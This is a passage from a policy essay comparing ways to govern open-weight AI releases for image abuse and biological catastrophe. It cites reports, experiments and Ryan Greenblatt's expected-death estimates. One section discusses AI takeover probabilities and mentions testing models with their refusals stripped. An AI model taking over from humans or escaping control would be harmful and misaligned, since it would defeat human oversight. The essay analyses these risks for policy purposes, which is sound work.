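NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed indicators and be ready to act. The report did not bind developers. Its advice to keep watching suits a danger that may appear with the next generation of models better than it suits image abuse, which already had victims and known tools.

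A single law can set different computing thresholds for different dangers, as the same executive order did. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Lawmakers could set a similar lower threshold for image generators, though testing whether a model undresses people in images would be more direct and cost very little.

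## The case for one policy, for two, and for a shared procedure

Most developers and governments treat image abuse and catastrophic risk separately, often because they wrote their rules in response to different events. The EU, for example, added its nudification ban after the Grok episode. Some arguments favour combining them in a single policy, with the same threshold and safeguards for both kinds of harm. Others favour keeping two policies, with different rules and different people in charge. A middle position is a shared procedure for setting a separate threshold for each hazard.

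### A single policy

The argument for a single policy has four premises:

- The same models can cause both kinds of harm.
- The same developers are responsible for both.
- The same safeguards work against both.
- Practice on present harms builds skills for dealing with later ones.

The full version seems to have few defenders, but parts of it are already common practice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* takes its safety terms from a NIST guide that lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alongside abusive content such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. Some developers also test for both kinds of harm. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the makers of an open Swiss model checked how useful it was for weapons before release. They included versions without the model's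 refusals, compared the risk with that of a shallow web search, and gave a Swiss government laboratory early access. In the same assessment, they tested whether the model would help people sexually abuse children. They didn't need to test for fake nudes because the model can't generate images.

The premise about shared models is true of a large chatbot that can also edit photographs, but not of a small image generator that cannot help with biology. The premise about shared developers has some support from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and assigned responsibility mainly to frontier developers and the bodies that govern AI. That finding fits biological misuse better than image abuse, where anonymous people who modify models and sites that offer them for download often stand between the developer and the victim.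 The premise about safeguards is only partly true, because obstacles that stop most casual offenders may not stop a few capable attackers.

The premise about practice is the most persuasive. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A government could build such a system for image abuse, which supplies plenty of cases, and later use it for rarer dangers. Frequent use would also expose the system's flaws sooner. Companies ticked the CyberTipline's misleading "Generative AI" box so often that the problem was noticed, but flaws in a form for biological incidents might go unnoticed for years.

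Some skills won't transfer, though. A team that removes pictures gets better at correcting harm after it happens, which is of little use against a pandemic. The skills most likely to transfer are those a developer uses before release, such as testing a model without its filters and deciding in advance what result would stop a launch.

The main problem with a single policy is its common threshold. A threshold that excludes every model a determined person could seriously misuse would exclude almost all image generators, while one that excludes only models that could help kill thousands of people would allow all of them. A defender can propose measuring expected harm instead of a particular ability, but nobody could then say with confidence which side of the threshold a text model was on, because an estimate of expected deaths from a biological attack can change a hundredfold with the assumed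 probability. The premise about practice supports shared tests and reporting but doesn't require a shared threshold.

### Separate policies

People who prefer separate policies say the two kinds of harm differ in the strength of the evidence, in urgency and in who is responsible. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* made this case in 2023, arguing that the evidence on biology and cybersecurity risks was overstated, while open models had already produced vast amounts of abusive imagery. It called on governments to act against image abuse in places such as sharing platforms, and to watch for early signs of other dangers. It also warned that making developers of open models liable for what others do with them would amount to banning such models.

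*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of AI policy in Africa, similarly distinguishes "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate risks come from existing systems. They are relatively tractable, and they get politicians' attention partly because politicians are themselves targets of deepfakes. Structural risks may grow as AI becomes more capable, and because they cross borders, no country can deal with them through domestic rules alone. The two kinds of risk therefore place different demands on institutions. A school or police force can help a student whose classmate made a fake nude of her, but can do little about a foreign developer's virology model.

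The gap in evidence between the two harms has narrowed since 2023, because newer models have given people substantial help with written plans for biological attacks. The remaining gap still justifies different kinds of evidence for each harm. It is less clear which harm is more urgent. People are suffering from image abuse now, but if a developer plans to publish the weights of a dangerous text model on Friday, the last chance to prevent that release is also this week.

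Separate policies can leave gaps because a release is still one decision. If a developer's catastrophe team can stop a launch but its everyday-harm team only handles complaints, nobody can stop a launch over image abuse. xAI's framework had this gap before the Grok episode.

A defender of separate policies can answer that the one for everyday harms need not wait until after release. The EU's nudification ban is separate from its rules on systemic risk, yet it applies as soon as a system reaches the market. The ban imposes a narrower duty than liability for all misuse, and its effects may in time show whether a duty that narrow drives open developers away.

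### One procedure with separate thresholds

*Beyond the Binary* offers a developed version of the middle position. Özcan and colleagues propose that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. Government AI safety institutes would work with specialists to set risk thresholds and test methods for particular threats. Developers would test their models against these before release, and the result would determine the form of access:

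| Result of the assessment | Access |
|---|---|
| Low risk under a credible standard | Open weights, as for most models |
| Above a risk threshold, but with clear scientific benefits | Downloads for verified researchers only |
| Too risky to share the weights, but useful for research | Experiments in a controlled environment, without direct access to the weights |
| No safe form of release | No release |

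The verified tier follows the example of biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers. It would cost money to run, and an approved researcher could still leak the weights, but it would preserve some of the scientific benefits that refusing all access would lose.

This procedure barely addresses everyday harm. Özcan and colleagues mention scams, fraud and deepfakes when they recommend teaching the public about AI, but not as reasons to withhold weights. Their proposal concerns advanced general-purpose models, and they argue against treating all open models alike, noting that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. Focusing on advanced models is sensible for biology, but a small image generator would normally stay open under their proposal, however easily people could use it to make fake nude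 images of others. The principle that openness should depend on demonstrated safety could also cover image abuse if someone added a threshold for it.

The World Internet Conference's report covers both kinds of harm. It classifies situations by how urgent they are and by how widespread, lasting and reversible their consequences would be.

| | Fairly localised consequences | Widespread consequences |
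|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before deployment, set limits in advance and prepare to intervene |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review periodically | Monitor over time and adjust |

A single fake nude would probably belong in the top left box, where reporting systems and platforms contain the harm. That may work for a hosted model, whose operator can switch a feature off, but it doesn't suit the release of an image generator's weights, which could lead to thousands of such cases over many years. An analyst who classifies the release instead of each image could put it in the top right box, where tests come first. The report sets no numerical limits for either dimension, so the choice of box depends on what the analyst counts as one situation.

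Separate thresholds also have to be clear enough to use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares how companies define dangerous help with biology. OpenAI's threshold covers help to "novice" actors, measured against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's covers help to actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic wrote that for one of its own thresholds it is "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure, test the same model and reach different decisions.

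A shared procedure could include a rule for unclear test results, and the rule could differ between hazards. OpenAI, for example, had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached its High threshold for biology, but applied the stricter rules as a precaution. Unclear results should be rarer for image abuse, because the test is more direct.

### Openness as a route to safety

Under any of these designs, a developer that withholds weights may lose safety benefits as well as commercial and scientific ones. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Columbia Convening, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. The more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists who took part argued that outsiders can find faults in open models, that people can adapt safety tools to their own languages and communities,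 and that a company running an open model won't find that a host has changed it overnight. They also argued that safety depends on the whole system and how it is used, so judging the model alone is never enough.

The report draws on the history of computer security. It quotes officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who describe a general consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would obtain the tools anyway. The comparison is reasonable for software flaws, which defenders can fix. It's much weaker for biological viruses, because a fix can't be sent to eight billion people the way a software patch can, and weaker still for intimate images, because the victim has no flaw to fix.

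The Convening's scope also limits what its conclusions can support. It concentrated on unintended harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and left highly capable attacks for a separate discussion. It included child safety, and although it otherwise focused on finished models, it discussed how hard it is for open developers to filter CSAM from image datasets. The participants' tools are most useful to someone who wants a safe product, unlike the maker of a nudify app. The Convening therefore makes a good case for publishing classifiers and test methods, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of every model. Several people who wrote the report work for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face.

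In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written in 2025 soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing such models with open weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than offering them only through well-protected hosted access. He starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and a rise of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a similar pandemic. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his higher figure would need a larger rise or some chance of much deadlier events. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

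He values the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much. Even so, he thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm, because they could reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from humans. Outside researchers could examine and modify the models, and the public would see more clearly what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other AI dangers at perhaps 20% of humanity.

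With a population of eight billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A release that reduced them by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives in expectation, enough to offset one year of biological harm. If the danger were a thousand times smaller, the release would have to reduce it by about 6% to save as many lives, which is far less plausible. Greenblatt and a critic could therefore disagree mostly because of their views on takeover, even if they agreed about biology. He also acknowledges that open weights might speed up AI development and so increase the risk of takeover. In that case there would be no benefit to weigh against the deaths from biological harm.

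Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases, which he says would impose a "large tax in blood". He thinks it would be aggressive for a company to make such a release without a decision by an impartial and legitimate third party. But he also advises people mainly worried about takeover not to campaign against the releases. He thinks developers should still leave virology data out of training, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and press for stricter screening of DNA orders.

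His view would change if models could greatly speed up AI research, survive and copy themselves without human help, or speed up research on new biological weapons. It would also change if AI companies gave outside safety researchers much better access to hosted models, since open weights would then add less. Open-weight models have become far more capable since he wrote, so a developer should recheck these conditions before relying on his conclusion.

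He also rejects opposing fairly harmless releases now to set a precedent for stopping dangerous ones later, because campaigners would face a hard political fight over something they didn't much believe in. This is a good objection to opposing releases only to set a precedent, but it doesn't apply to people who want to prevent image abuse for its own sake. His main argument also offers little support for open image generators, because researchers would probably learn little about controlling advanced AI from access to one.

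### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some people favour separate policies, or want less attention paid to catastrophic risks, because they fear that those risks distract from people who are already suffering. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price quotes, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that the focus on existential risk diverts policy attention and funding, and that the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

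Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

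The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The first two rows use a five-point scale and the others a ten-point scale.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | −0.42 | +0.11 |

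If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one of the six is, a fall of 0.42 points that narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also rated AI as more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whatever they had read.

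This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It doesn't measure the effect of years of news coverage, and it reveals little about budgets. A person can rate both dangers nine out of ten without having to choose between them, but a regulator whose 20 specialists spend a month testing a text model on virology can't use that month to pursue nudify sites. Public concern may influence how many specialists the regulator gets, but officials, companies and donors decide what those specialists do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open questions about institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

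Evidence about lawmakers comes closer to answering those questions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more investment in AI, more influence for technology executives and more laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They find little support for either. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues add that attention to one danger can increase attention to others, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

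*Regulating AI* (2026) found the same pattern in reports by US state committees on AI, 44% of which discussed misinformation and none of which discussed AI systems pursuing their own goals. At the state level, present harms seem to have crowded out at least one catastrophic risk. But a committee can discuss misinformation without paying anyone to deal with it, so this isn't evidence about spending either.

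Crowding out seems most plausible at AI companies, because their frameworks allow weapons risks, but not image abuse, to hold up a release. Yet nobody has shown that the staff who test for weapons risks would otherwise have tested image generators. To find out, researchers would need several years of figures for staff and spending on each kind of harm, which few companies publish. A basic image test takes so little work that a company could add it without giving up much biology testing. Competition for money is probably greater after release, when moderation and victim support need many people for as long as the abuse continues.

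### Four releases under three designs

To compare the designs, suppose four releases are due in the same month. The facts are invented, and some people would disagree with the judgements in the last column. Greenblatt, for example, might not oppose publishing the text model's weights.

| Release | What tests show | Sensible result |
|---|---|---|
| Small open image generator | A beginner can undress someone in a photograph in five minutes, faster than with any existing open model | Withhold the weights until the developer has retrained it |
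| Open text model strong in biology | It helps beginners with known viruses much more than any public source or model does | Offer hosted access with safeguards, without publishing the weights |
| Hosted model with both abilities | Its biology safeguards work, but nobody has tested its image editor on photographs of real people | Launch it without the image editor |
| Adapter trained on one real person | It makes nude images of a woman who hasn't consented | Keep it off download sites |

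The developer then retrains the image generator on filtered data. A skilled person now needs two days to restore the ability, so publishing the retrained version would be reasonable.

The single policy in this example bars open weights for any model that a determined person could use to do serious harm, and requires every host to make users prove that a recognised institution vouches for them. The separate policies have specialists test whether advanced models can help with weapons and cyberattacks before release, and leave platforms and police to deal with image abuse afterwards. The shared procedure has developers answer the same questions about every model, but sets one threshold for help with viruses and another for how easily a beginner can make a nude image.

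| Release | Single policy | Separate policies | Shared procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | Blocks it, but also wrongly blocks the retrained version | Wrongly lets it through | Blocks it, then allows the retrained version |
| Text model | Blocks the weights | Blocks the weights | Blocks the weights |
| Hosted model | Wrongly blocks most users | Wrongly lets the image editor through | Allows everything except the image editor |
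| Adapter | Bans it, but can't stop an anonymous uploader | Blocks it on platforms that enforce their rules | Wrongly lets it through if only developers follow the procedure |

The single policy is too strict because a rule designed for the most determined attacker gives little weight to safeguards that only add friction. It would also require an institution to vouch for everyone who wants to brighten a holiday photograph. If the policy required only an email address, those users could get access again, but so could someone planning a biological attack. Raising the threshold to cover only mass deaths would allow the release of both versions of the image generator and the adapter.

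The separate policies fail when nobody examines image abuse before launch, because many people will have copies of the image generator by the time platforms delete it. These policies handle the adapter best, because they place the duty on the sites that distribute it. But a site that banned every adapter of a real person would go too far, because it would also block an actor who wanted to share a harmless likeness of himself. The site should have some way to accept proof of consent.

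All three designs block the release of the text model's weights, but only because the test result in the example is clear. If the result were unclear, each design would need a rule for whether to allow release. If the separate policies used a computing threshold to choose which models to test, they might also miss a text model trained efficiently enough to fall below it.

The shared procedure gives the best results for the two generators and the hosted model, but it would be far too slow for adapters. If a full assessment took one person a week, assessing the 446,000 adapters that Civitai's users trained in 2024 would take almost 10,000 people working for a year. Spending ten minutes on each adapter to check whether it depicts a real person and makes sexual images would take about 41 people. Platforms would have to do these checks because people who upload abusive adapters won't do them.

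Published versions of the shared procedure would do worse than the one in the table. Under Özcan and colleagues' proposal, the text model would go to verified researchers or stay closed, but the image generator would normally stay open and the adapter would not be covered. Tse and colleagues also limit their framework to models near the frontier, to avoid burdening the wider open ecosystem. Both proposals would need a duty for platforms and a threshold for image abuse that applies to small models.

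Separate policies could also avoid most of their mistakes by adding an image test before release. The remaining difference would be mainly organisational. With the hosted model, two teams might each approve the part they had tested and assume the other had checked the image editor. Under a shared procedure, one person would have to sign off both results before launch.
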